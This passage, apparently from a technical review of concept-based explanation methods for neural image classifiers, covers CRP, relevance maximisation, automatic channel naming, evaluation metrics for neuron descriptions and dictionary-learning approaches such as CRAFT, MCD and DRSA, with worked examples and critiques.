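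The relevance missing from the displayed maps belongs to the other channels, and their maps would recover it. CRP loses relevance only to biases and stabilisers, as LRP does. The criticism therefore applies mainly to how people use the method. Someone who looks at five of 512 maps may take them for the whole explanation, even though the rest of the evidence is spread over unexamined channels. Reporting the share of relevance that the displayed maps cover would show the gap, provided the share is calculated from absolute values so that positive and negative channels cannot cancel.

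### Computing cost

One forward pass and one backward pass give the relevance of every channel in every layer, which is enough to rank the channels. Each concept-conditional heatmap then requires another backward pass with its own mask. In Schnake and colleagues' notation, where $f$ is the compute needed for one forward and backward pass, CRP needs $f$ to score the concepts and $Kf$ to map $K$ of them to pixels. DictXAI needs a single pass for both, after an extra step that breaks the picture down into its concepts.

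The extra passes are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once. Achtibat and colleagues timed CRP on two cards from 2017 and 2018. Ranking the channels of VGG-16 and mapping the most relevant ones took less than a second per picture. Mapping all 512 channels in one layer took 11.6 seconds on the older card and 8 on the newer, or about 16 milliseconds per map. With the settings they used, integrated gradients needed 100 steps per map, and each step involves a pass through the network.

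Composition graphs take more computation because the number of routes multiplies. If a user keeps the three most relevant channels at each step and divides relevance at four successive levels, CRP needs $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ passes to keep every route separate.

The slowest step is preparing example pictures for each channel, which a user has to do only once for each network, before the first explanation. The ranking identifies channels by number, so a user needs these pictures to see what channel 102, for example, responds to. Achtibat and colleagues ran 50,000 ImageNet pictures through VGG-16 to collect examples for every channel in its 13 convolutional layers, which took 27 minutes on the older card and 21 on the newer. Cropping and masking the examples took another 50 minutes on the older card and 28 on the newer.

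## How can one tell what a channel represents without labelled examples?

CRP identifies channels only by number, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. The usual way is to look at reference samples, which are pictures chosen from a dataset to show the channel's pattern. The pictures don't need labels, but the method needs a large collection to choose from, usually the network's own training or test data. A person or another AI model then has to work out what the chosen pictures have in common.

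### Choosing pictures by activation

Activation maximisation looks for pictures that activate a channel as strongly as possible. One version creates them by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until the activation is high. Achtibat and colleagues choose pictures from a dataset instead, citing user studies in which people found the artificial images harder to interpret than photographs.

Ranking the pictures requires a single number for each. The two common choices are the sum and the maximum of the channel's activations $z_i(x)$ over all positions $i$ of picture $x$:

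$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x)$$

The user runs every picture through the network, sorts the pictures by the sum or maximum of the channel's activations, and keeps the top few, often eight. The sum favours patterns that cover much of a picture, such as the texture of water, while the maximum favours a single strong occurrence.

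Using the sum or the maximum as the target can completely change the interpretation. For channel 323 in a late layer of VGG-16, the sum selects pictures with a maritime theme, while the maximum selects mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, the sum selects round shapes and orange objects, while the maximum selects bow ties and neckties. The right target depends on the size of the channel's pattern, which the user does not know in advance.

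### Choosing pictures by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which ranks pictures by how much the channel contributed to an output:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $R_i(x \mid \theta)$ is the relevance at position $i$, and $\theta$ includes the class whose score CRP is explaining.

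A case with two features shows why the rankings can differ. Suppose two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, feed one neuron, $y = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$, where $w_1$ is positive and $w_2$ is negative. Their relevance is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{w_i x_i}{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b}\, R_y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$. A picture with activations $(8, 9)$ gives a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Nothing reaches the later layers through this neuron, so both features have zero relevance. A picture with activations $(3, 1)$ gives $y = 2$. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, the features receive 3 and −1. Activation maximisation would select the $(8, 9)$ picture to represent both features, although neither feature contributes to the output for that picture.

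Achtibat and colleagues also measured how activation relates to relevance in one layer of one trained ResNet. Across the neurons of one channel, the correlation between mean activation and mean relevance was only 0.111. Choosing reference samples, however, means comparing pictures rather than neurons. For a single strongly activating neuron, the correlation across pictures was 0.547, so activation was a moderate guide to relevance there.

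Choosing example images by activation or by relevance can give different impressions of a channel, as with channel 350 of VGG-16. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and coarse-textured produce. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight are vehicles and the others are bananas and artichokes. But the three classes with the most relevance are alligators, limousines and crocodiles, and the pictures chosen by relevance are mostly grey. The network apparently uses the channel's response to coarse texture to recognise reptile scales. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for the top alligator picture, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance, but ranked 27th, with 0.8%, for the top picture by activation, an ambulance.

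The first layer of a bird classifier provides a better test of relevance maximisation because its filters act directly on red, green and blue, so their weights show which colours they respond to. Activation maximisation selects green pictures for both channel 38 and channel 55, while relevance maximisation selects yellow ones for channel 55. The weights are consistent with this. Both filters respond to green, but 38 suppresses red and 55 suppresses blue. Yellow on a screen is red plus green without blue, so it activates channel 55 strongly and channel 38 much less. The activation-based pictures correctly show that channel 55 responds to green, but not how it differs from channel 38.

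Relevance maximisation was also less sensitive to the choice between sum and maximum in VGG-16, but a stable selection can still mislead. When the two methods both used the sum, the sets they selected shared less than 30% of their pictures on average.

Users can make the ranking more specific by computing relevance for one class at a time. The top pictures for channel 457 show a confusing mixture of objects. Sorted by class, they show strawberries, ambulances with red stripes and hens with red skin on their heads, which makes it obvious that they share the colour red. This does not require class labels, because the network computes a score for every class.

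Relevance maximisation selects pictures by their relevance scores, so it cannot find pictures to represent a suppressing channel that the z⁺-rule leaves without relevance. The top of the ranking also shows only pictures in which the channel supported the class, while those in which it counted against the class are at the bottom. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at activation-based and relevance-based samples together.

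### Cropping and masking the pictures

Even a well-chosen photograph contains many things besides the channel's pattern. The simplest remedy is to crop it to the receptive field of the most active or most relevant neuron, which is the part of the picture that can affect that neuron. LRP's flat rule can find this region because it ignores the weights. Starting from the neuron, it gives relevance to every pixel in the receptive field and to no others.

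In late layers the receptive field may cover the whole picture. Achtibat and colleagues therefore also compute a heatmap that starts from the channel's own activation. They blur it slightly and black out the parts of the picture where it falls below 40% of its maximum. This heatmap shows where the pattern occurs, while one computed from a class score would show where the network used the pattern for that class.

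One channel's reference samples included a bird with a bright red spot on its head and a power drill giving off a blue spark. The masks showed that the channel was responding to stripes on the bird's breast and thin, hair-like sparks beside the drill. The researchers admit in a footnote that the red spot and blue spark had misled them too.

Masking can also mislead, because the chosen 40% threshold removes weaker evidence that the channel may need. If a channel responds to an animal on a branch but most of the relevance falls on the animal, the mask could hide the branch and make the channel look like an animal detector.

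### Naming channels automatically

VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers, too many for most people to inspect. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, give the job to a model of the CLIP type, which represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. Their system, SemanticLens, collects the pictures that most activate a channel, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and uses CRP to crop them. The CLIP-type model $F$ turns each crop into a vector, and the average represents channel $k$:

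$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

where $E_k$ is the set of crops. SemanticLens then compares $\vartheta_k$ with the vectors for a predefined list of labels. It scores each label by its cosine similarity to $\vartheta_k$, minus the similarity of an empty text template, and assigns the best label if the score passes a threshold.

Like TCAV, a predefined list depends partly on which concepts the user thinks of, but a channel that matches nothing on the list stays visibly unlabelled. When Dreyer and colleagues analysed the class "ox" in a ResNet-50, they looked at the pictures for one unlabelled channel and identified it as representing palm trees. The system also depends on what its interpreter learned. For skin-cancer pictures, the user supplied no concept examples, but the researchers used a CLIP model already trained on medical pictures and text about skin lesions.

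SemanticLens also rates how easy a channel is to interpret. Its clarity score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of reference samples. To detect polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated patterns, SemanticLens splits the samples into two clusters and measures how far apart their combined vectors are. In studies with more than 218 participants, the scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. But they measure agreement only among the reference samples, so a channel whose top 30 pictures all show dogs can have high clarity even if it responds almost as strongly to cars.

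*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name channels in free text. GPT-4o receives a VGG-16 channel's reference samples with their heatmaps and describes the pattern they share. Given a second prompt, it describes how that pattern appears in the image under analysis and how it relates to the predicted class. Given a third, it combines the answers for the five most relevant channels into a summary.

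GPT-4o named one VGG-16 channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The channel was relevant to a picture that VGG-16 classified as a cheeseburger, and the heatmap highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries resemble sticks and often accompany cheeseburgers. CRP supports the claims that the channel contributed to the classification and that its relevance was concentrated on the fries. GPT-4o drew its explanation from general knowledge, and the prompt had included association between objects as a possible answer. The explanation is plausible, but the procedure does not test whether VGG-16 learned that association.

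The summaries can also overstate how much of a prediction they explain. For a photograph of a lizard, the summary gives the five channels 40.62%, 21.35%, 21.29%, 8.60% and 8.14%. These add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be shares of these five channels' combined relevance, not of the relevance for the whole prediction.

To evaluate the descriptions, Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about explanations of eight pictures. The volunteers agreed in 78% of responses that the description matched a pattern in the reference samples, and in 61% that it identified the highlighted area of the original picture. They called the explanation useful in 92% of responses for the most relevant channel, compared with 56–58% for the other four. The volunteers judged whether the text fitted the pictures they were shown, but did not use it to predict how the channel would respond to new ones.

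### Scoring a description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose judging a description by how well it predicts which inputs activate a channel strongly and which do not. They show that the common practice of checking a description against the most activating pictures measures only recall, the share of those pictures that fit the description. It does not measure precision, the share of all pictures fitting the description that activate the channel. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the channel by the number that do at least one of these.

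Their example is a channel that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description of a channel is "pet", recall cannot distinguish it from the overly general "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog". Only IoU identifies the correct description. The LLEXICORP question about reference samples has the same weakness as recall, so an overly general name could have earned high agreement.

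Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. One randomly deletes half of the labels for a correct concept, and the other adds extra ones. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 measures, only five passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The researchers say passing is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise scoring a description on data that wasn't used to write it.

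A good measure can still fail on a badly chosen sample. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a pipeline in which a model describes a feature from up to five top samples, then uses the description to classify held-out positive samples and random negatives. In early results, adding heatmaps typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2, which suggests that showing the model where to look helps. But random negatives are often too easy. Suppose a feature represents pets, and 10 of 1,000 pictures show pets while 99 show other animals. A test with all 10 pets and 10 random negatives would include about one other animal, so the description "animal" would have an F1 score of about 0.95. On all 1,000 pictures, its score would be about 0.17. Oikarinen and colleagues list this mixture of top and random samples among the practices that fail their tests.

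### Matching units to DNA motifs

Biologists have catalogued many motifs, the short DNA patterns that proteins called transcription factors bind to when regulating genes. In genomics, these catalogues provide an independent way to check interpretations. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses one to interpret a convolutional network. The network reads stretches of 512 DNA letters and predicts how accessible each stretch is to proteins in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo.

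The study first narrows down the channels, which it calls units. Its procedure, CUTTIE, groups units with correlated relevance scores into a tree. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether a group's relevance carries information about measured differences between cell types beyond the relevance of the layer's other units. It tests smaller groups only within groups that pass. If the tests' assumptions hold, the chance of any false finding across the five layers is at most 2.5%. CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units.

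To interpret a selected unit, the researchers apply relevance maximisation to DNA. They take the stretches most accessible in the relevant cell type, rank them by the unit's relevance, keep the top 500 and compute a concept-conditional map for each. TF-MoDISco groups recurring high-relevance segments into patterns, and a matching tool compares these with 1,019 motifs in the JASPAR database. Patterns from first-layer units matched the motifs of GATA2 for endoderm, TFAP2E for neural crest and TP73 for epidermal cells, all factors with known roles in those cell types. The network was not given motif information in training, so these matches are better evidence of what a unit represents than a person's impression of a set of pictures.

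The error control covers only the selection of units, and the researchers call the maps and the matching descriptive. Because the pipeline reports the closest motif in the database, it could give a misleading name to a pattern that the database lacks.

Their simulation also shows that a clear pattern proves little about biology. They built a network in which some units detected motifs that affected the outcome, while others detected motifs that had no effect but that the network used as shortcuts. In one run, ranking by relevance selected eight units. Five were shortcuts, and their motifs looked just as clean as the others. The ranking correctly identified units that the network used, but it could not show whether their motifs affected the outcome.

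### What a few examples can hide

Eight pictures are only 0.016% of a set of 50,000, so if a channel has several uses, all eight can show the same one. Neither a person nor GPT-4o can name a use that the pictures don't show. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in one layer of their ResNet as responding to long-furred animals on grass, but also list it under "Indian person". Either description alone would sound convincing, but the neuron may respond to both, or the repeated number may be a misprint.

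The choice of pictures also limits what one can learn about a channel. When every picture shows a bird, the top samples share many features, and it is hard to tell which one the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues suggest adding more varied pictures, but one would still miss a response to anything that appears in none of them.

Someone who controls the network could also choose what the reference samples show. To hide the purpose of channel A, a developer could make A respond to flowers with an activation of 100, make channel B respond to them with 101, and have the next neuron subtract B from A. For pictures of flowers, the result is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the later layers receive nothing from this neuron. A would still look like a flower detector under activation maximisation.

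Relevance maximisation would ignore these flowers, because their relevance is zero. But if B responded with 99, the neuron would pass on a small activation of 1. LRP's basic rule would then give A 100 times the neuron's relevance and B −99 times, which could put the flowers at the top of A's relevance ranking too. The z⁺-rule would give A no more than the neuron's relevance, so this trick would be much less effective against it.

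## What if a concept is spread over several channels?

CRP treats each channel as a single concept. Achtibat and colleagues call this a simplification and say that sets of channels generally encode concepts. The simplification fails when a channel is polysemantic, because its relevance then mixes several unrelated patterns. It also fails when a network represents one pattern with several channels, because no single channel's relevance measures the whole pattern.

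Channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 responds mainly to white lettering. It helps the network recognise safes, whistles and can openers because many ImageNet pictures of those objects carry a watermark. It is also relevant in pictures of pumas, because of the whiskers, and in pictures of spider webs, because of the threads. The name "thin white lines" would cover all of these uses, but it would hide the fact that whiskers are real evidence of a puma while a watermark is not evidence of a safe.

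### Four channels for buttons

Achtibat and colleagues also looked for channels that might share a concept. For each pair of channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, they computed the cosine similarity between the two activation grids on each of the pair's reference samples, then averaged the results. Channel 446 and its neighbours formed a cluster. Their samples show typewriter keys, laptop keyboards, telephone buttons, dials and roof shingles, so it would be natural to merge them into one concept called "buttons".

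CRP shows that channels can activate in partly the same places but affect a prediction differently. In a picture of a remote control, channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 overlap in this way. Channels 7 and 94, which represent round buttons, have positive relevance for "remote control", while channel 357, which represents the layout of a keyboard, has negative relevance. In a picture of a laptop, channel 357 has positive relevance for "laptop", and channels 7 and 94 have negative relevance. Channel 446 has little or no relevance for either class, but a lot for "typewriter keyboard".

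Merging the channels would partly cancel their scores, and the explanation would lose the distinction that the network uses to tell the classes apart. Similar activations are therefore not a sufficient reason to merge channels. The researchers picked this one cluster as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Directions instead of channels

A small example shows how a concept can be spread over channels and still be recoverable. Suppose a layer has two channels. Wheels activate them in the ratio 2 to 1, and windows in the ratio 1 to 3. A picture with one unit of wheels and two units of windows then has the activations

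$$1 \cdot (2,1) + 2 \cdot (1,3) = (4,7)$$

Each channel responds to both patterns, so both channels are polysemantic, and we can't tell from 4 or 7 alone how much of the picture is wheels. But each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the weights along those directions, 1 and 2, are how much of each concept the picture contains.

A CAV is a direction of this kind, found with the user's examples. Other methods look for directions using only the activations. Fel and colleagues showed that most of them solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning, which approximates activations as weighted sums of a set of learned directions:

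$$\min_{U,V} \; \lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one picture or piece of a picture. Each column of $V$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in the corresponding picture or piece. The expression sums the squared errors over all entries. The methods differ mainly in the restrictions they place on $U$ and $V$.

ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani and others published in 2019, cuts pictures of one class into segments of several sizes, enlarges each segment to the size the network expects and fills the rest of the frame with a constant value. K-means clustering then groups the activation vectors that the network produces for these segments. Rules of thumb remove outliers, such as clusters that come from a single picture. The centre of each remaining cluster becomes a CAV, and TCAV scores its importance.

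In the formula, k-means allows only a single 1 in each row of $U$, with zeros everywhere else, so a segment that shows both wheels and windows has to count as one or the other. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, also object that the segmentation algorithm does not use the network, so its segments may not correspond to anything the network recognises. Enlarging and padding the segments also distorts their shape, discards their scale and creates pictures unlike those in the training data.

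Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular and picks the directions along which the activations vary most. In the example, it could not return both wheels and windows, because $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are not perpendicular. It can also miss a concept that appears in every picture of a class, such as a dog's head, because a constant feature adds no variation.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. Concepts can then only add to each other, so they tend to be parts of objects. NMF suits layers that follow a ReLU because their activations are never negative. ICE, a 2021 method by Ruihan Zhang and others, applies NMF or PCA to the activations at each position of whole pictures, so it needs no segments. The weights in $U$ show where each concept occurs. ICE takes its importance scores from TCAV.

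As Vielhaben and colleagues describe ICE, each row of $A$ holds the activations at one position in a picture, so the same grass would get the same weights wherever it appeared. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that ICE would count grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts. That would follow if each row held a whole picture's activation grid.

### CRAFT's crops and its recursion

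CRAFT also uses NMF, but on random crops. It starts from all the pictures the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because the goal is to explain the network, not the labels. It resizes each crop to full size, which is less artificial than ACE's padding because modern networks are often trained on crops. It averages each channel over all positions in a crop, then factorises the matrix of these averages for all the crops. To analyse a new picture, it keeps the concept vectors fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best reproduce the picture's activations.

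A user of ACE or ICE has to choose a layer in advance, and the choice matters because later layers increasingly blend a class's patterns together. CRAFT can split a concept that seems to mix several patterns. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest weight for that concept, collects their activations from an earlier layer and factorises them. The new concept vectors are sub-concepts of the old one, and the user can repeat the step. Someone still has to decide which concepts are unclear and when to stop.

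### What the factorisations trade away

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Reconstruction error is relative to the size of the activations. Instability measures how much the concept vectors change when the method runs on a different subset of the pictures.

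| Method | Reconstruction error | Weights equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 |
| k-means | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 95% / 95% / 95% | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 68% / 44% / 64% | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, as theory guarantees, but it represents every picture as a mix of all the concepts. The concepts also change noticeably with a different sample of pictures, and the reconstructed activations can be negative, which a ReLU never outputs. K-means assigns each picture one concept, and its results are the most stable and the easiest to read, but it has the largest error. NMF comes within 0.03 of PCA's error, sets roughly half to two-thirds of the weights to zero, and is less than half as unstable as PCA. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise and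 cite earlier studies in which people found its concepts easy to interpret.

Part of the gap in stability may come from how stability is measured. Vectors with no negative entries, all drawn from pictures of one class, tend to point in similar directions, so mismatching two of them lowers measured stability only a little. Mismatching two of PCA's vectors lowers it much more because they are perpendicular.

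The errors are also large for every method. Even the lowest, 0.54, is more than half the size of the activations. These errors matter for any importance score because the methods compute importance by feeding the approximation $UV^{\top}$, not the original activations, into the rest of the network.

### Scoring the extracted concepts

A concept can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction. Grass may be prominent in the activations for a picture of a St Bernard even if it doesn't affect the predicted breed. Every extraction method therefore needs a second step to score each concept's importance. ACE and ICE use TCAV's derivative, which tends to become noisier the further the layer is from the output.

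CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which come from a field called sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, does this many times and records how the class score varies. Let $m$ be the list of random numbers, $m_{\sim j}$ the same list without the one for concept $j$, and $h$ the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim j}}\big[\text{Var}_{m_j}\big(h((u \odot m)V^{\top}) \mid m_{\sim j}\big)\big]}{\text{Var}_m\big(h((u \odot m)V^{\top})\big)}$$

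where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept stays fixed and only concept $j$ varies.

Unlike relevance, the index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept raised or lowered the score. If three concepts contribute 6, −3 and 1 to a score that is their sum, their indices are proportional to the squares of those contributions, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Relevance also divides the score among the concepts, but the indices don't, because each index includes all of its concept's interactions with the others. If the score is the product of two concepts, each has an index of 57%, so the two add up to more than 100%.

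In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues apply the method to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear in training pictures of snow shovelling. The name "ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of the crops, and it is open to the same doubts as a name for a channel.

Importance scores for single pictures also show how the concepts a network relies on vary within a class. In the 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues counted how often each concept was the most important and measured the network's accuracy on those pictures. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

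### Subspaces and completeness

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept that varies, such as the livery of different police vans. Vielhaben and colleagues' Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) therefore represents each concept as a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions. MCD collects activation vectors from individual positions and writes each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. It clusters together vectors that help to reconstruct each other. It then runs PCA within each cluster to find the directions that span the concept, and uses a heuristic to choose how many to keep. One further subspace, the orthogonal complement, contains everything perpendicular to all the concept subspaces.

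Any activation vector $\phi$ is then a sum of one part $\phi^l$ from each subspace. In a network whose last step is linear, the class score is $\phi \cdot w + b$, where $w$ holds the class weights and $b$ is the bias. The relevance of concept $l$ is $r^l = \phi^l \cdot w$, and

$$\sum_l r^l = \sum_l \phi^l \cdot w = \phi \cdot w$$

so the relevance scores add up to the class score, apart from the bias. This is MCD's completeness guarantee. With class weights of $(2,1)$, the picture of wheels and windows has a score of $2 \cdot 4 + 7 = 15$. Wheels receive $(2,1) \cdot (2,1) = 5$ and windows receive $(2,6) \cdot (2,1) = 10$. Dividing the score by channel instead gives 8 and 7, which also add up to 15.

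The guarantee is useful for bookkeeping, but it is weak evidence that the concepts are right, because the same algebra works for randomly chosen subspaces. It also needs a stricter condition than Vielhaben and colleagues' assumption that no two subspaces overlap. Three different lines in a plane meet that assumption, yet a vector can be split among them in many ways. The split is unique only if all the directions together are linearly independent.

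To measure how much the named concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues use the class weights:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

Here $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ in the orthogonal complement. They add concepts until $\eta$ reaches 0.5. In their example of a police van, this gives concepts that seem to represent windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The complement mainly covers the background and is the only part that counts against the class. Half of the squared length of $w$ lies outside the named concepts, but that figure doesn't measure how much of a single picture's score those concepts account for.

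Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD reaches a given $\eta$ with far fewer concepts than methods with one direction per concept. Some of this advantage comes from using more dimensions per concept. A random $d$-dimensional subspace of the layer's $F$-dimensional space has an average $\eta$ of $d/F$, so concepts with more dimensions cover more of $w$ whatever they represent. A fairer comparison would fix the total number of directions.

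In their other, more informative test, they blanked out each concept's region in order of relevance, filled the gap with plausible surroundings and tracked a ResNet-50's accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or a k-means version of MCD. With PCA, and with a version of MCD that forces the subspaces to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first removal because one concept covered the whole object. Such a concept is little more informative than an ordinary heatmap.

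"Completeness" has a different meaning in ConceptSHAP, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and others introduced in 2020. As in the coin-flip example at the start, it is the share of the network's accuracy above guessing that remains when predictions use only the concept scores. If the network is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes and predictions from the concept scores are 70% accurate, completeness is $(0.7 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.75$. ConceptSHAP then gives each concept its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to completeness over all orders of adding the concepts. In the coin-flip example, each of the $m$ flips gets $1/m$.

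Unlike MCD's guarantee, this score can be low, so it actually tests a set of concepts. But a high score means only that the concepts contain enough information to predict the class. The network may use that information differently or rely on something else correlated with it.

### Rotating the activations to separate relevance

The button channels showed that grouping by activation can merge concepts that the network uses in opposite ways. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, avoid this by choosing directions according to relevance. They insert an extra step into a trained network that rotates the activations $a$ with an orthogonal matrix $U$ and immediately rotates them back:

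$$a' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k U_k^{\top} a = a$$

(This $U$ is a rotation, not the matrix of weights in the earlier formula.) The output does not change, but between the two rotations the activations lie in $K$ separate blocks, one for each subspace. LRP can pass relevance through a block just as CRP passes it through a channel. The relevance of block $k$ is

$$R_k = (U_k^{\top} a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top} c), \qquad c_j = R_j / a_j$$

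The vector $c$ describes how strongly the output responds to each activation. The blocks' relevance scores add up to the same total as the channels' for any rotation, so the explanation still satisfies LRP's conservation property.

The simplest version, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. If $c$ equaled $a$, this would be PCA without centring. Because $c$ depends on the network's response, PRCA can ignore a direction in which $a$ varies a lot if that direction doesn't affect the output.

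The results suggest that relevance is spread widely over channels. In a middle layer of VGG-16, the average relevance for 50 ImageNet classes was 11.47 for the whole layer, 0.97 for the best single channel for each class, 1.81 for PCA's first direction, and 13.63 for PRCA's first direction.

A direction can have more relevance than the total because the remaining directions have negative relevance. For example, with $a = (3,3)$ and $c = (2,-1)$, two channels have relevance 6 and −3. PRCA would choose a direction with relevance 6.24, which leaves −3.24 for the other. A rotation by 45 degrees would give 3 and 0, so the explanation would no longer show that the channels have opposing effects. All three pairs add up to 3, so conservation doesn't determine which rotation is right, and a method that maximises relevance will favour one with larger opposing scores.

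Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) looks for several subspaces at once. Let $R^{+}_{k,n}$ be the relevance of subspace $k$ for example $n$, with negative values replaced by zero. DRSA solves

$$\max_{U} \; \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(R^{+}_{k,n}\big)^2\right)^{1/4}\right]^2 \quad \text{subject to } U^{\top}U = I$$

The square inside the inner sum favors subspaces that are highly relevant for a few examples over subspaces that are moderately relevant for all. Over two examples, relevance of 10 and 0 gives a root mean square of 7.1, while 5 and 5 gives 5. The outer part favors balance between subspaces. Two subspaces with inner scores of 4 and 4 give an objective of 4, while scores of 8 and 0 give 2. For a picture of a basketball game, four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

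The balancing term may explain why DRSA works with perpendicular subspaces, even though the same restriction made MCD put the whole object into one concept. However, DRSA's objective ignores negative relevance, so evidence against a class, such as round buttons for "laptop", does not directly affect the choice of subspaces.

### The test with four subspaces

Chormai and colleagues tested DRSA by patch-flipping. They made a heatmap for each of the four subspaces, removed the most relevant patches from all the heatmaps in parallel, filled the gaps and tracked the class score. If the subspaces highlight different pieces of evidence, the score should fall quickly. The table gives the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better. LRP and Shapley values are the attribution methods used to make the heatmaps, and NFNet-F0 is a more recent image classifier.

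| How the activations are divided | VGG-16, LRP | VGG-16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| Channels grouped by labelled concept | 3.36 | 3.30 | not tested |
| Subspaces fitted to activations only | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 |

DRSA did best or tied for best in every setting. The comparison with subspaces fitted to activations is the most useful, because it isolates the effect of using relevance. The effect was clear for VGG-16 with LRP and absent for NFNet-F0. With Shapley values, which took so much computation that the researchers used only ten pictures per class, the difference between the two methods was about the size of the error bar.

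For VGG-16, random subspaces also scored much better than no division. They account for 1.90 of DRSA's improvement of 3.16 (60%) with LRP, and for 85% of the improvement with Shapley values. Most of the improvement for that network therefore comes from having four heatmaps instead of one, and a smaller part from choosing the subspaces well. For NFNet-F0, random subspaces account for only 20% of the improvement, so most of it comes from choosing the subspaces well.

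The test also gives higher scores to subspaces that highlight different places. But many concepts occupy the same place, as colour and texture do on a bird's feathers. Separating those two correctly would raise the score little, although it would help show which of them the network used, which a heatmap cannot do.

### The price of leaving the channels

Channels are already part of the network, so two people who apply CRP to the same network get the same channel 102 without fitting anything. Learned directions need an extra optimisation step. For DRSA, Chormai and colleagues used 10,000 activation vectors per class, and fitting took about 10 minutes on one graphics card for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. At 10 minutes each, fitting all thousand ImageNet classes would take about a week.

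The user also has to choose the number of concepts. With four subspaces in a layer of 512 channels, each DRSA subspace has 128 dimensions. That is enough for several unrelated patterns, so a subspace can be polysemantic too. In MCD, the user chooses a target for $\eta$ instead of the number of concepts.

Concepts fitted separately for each class are hard to compare across classes. CRP could show that channel 357 supports "laptop" and counts against "remote control" because both classes use the same channel. If each class had its own concepts, the user would first have to work out which ones correspond. Fitting one set of concepts to several classes avoids this. Chormai and colleagues fitted eight subspaces to six kinds of butterfly and found one for white dots, which monarchs and admirals shared, and another for an orange and black texture that only monarchs had.

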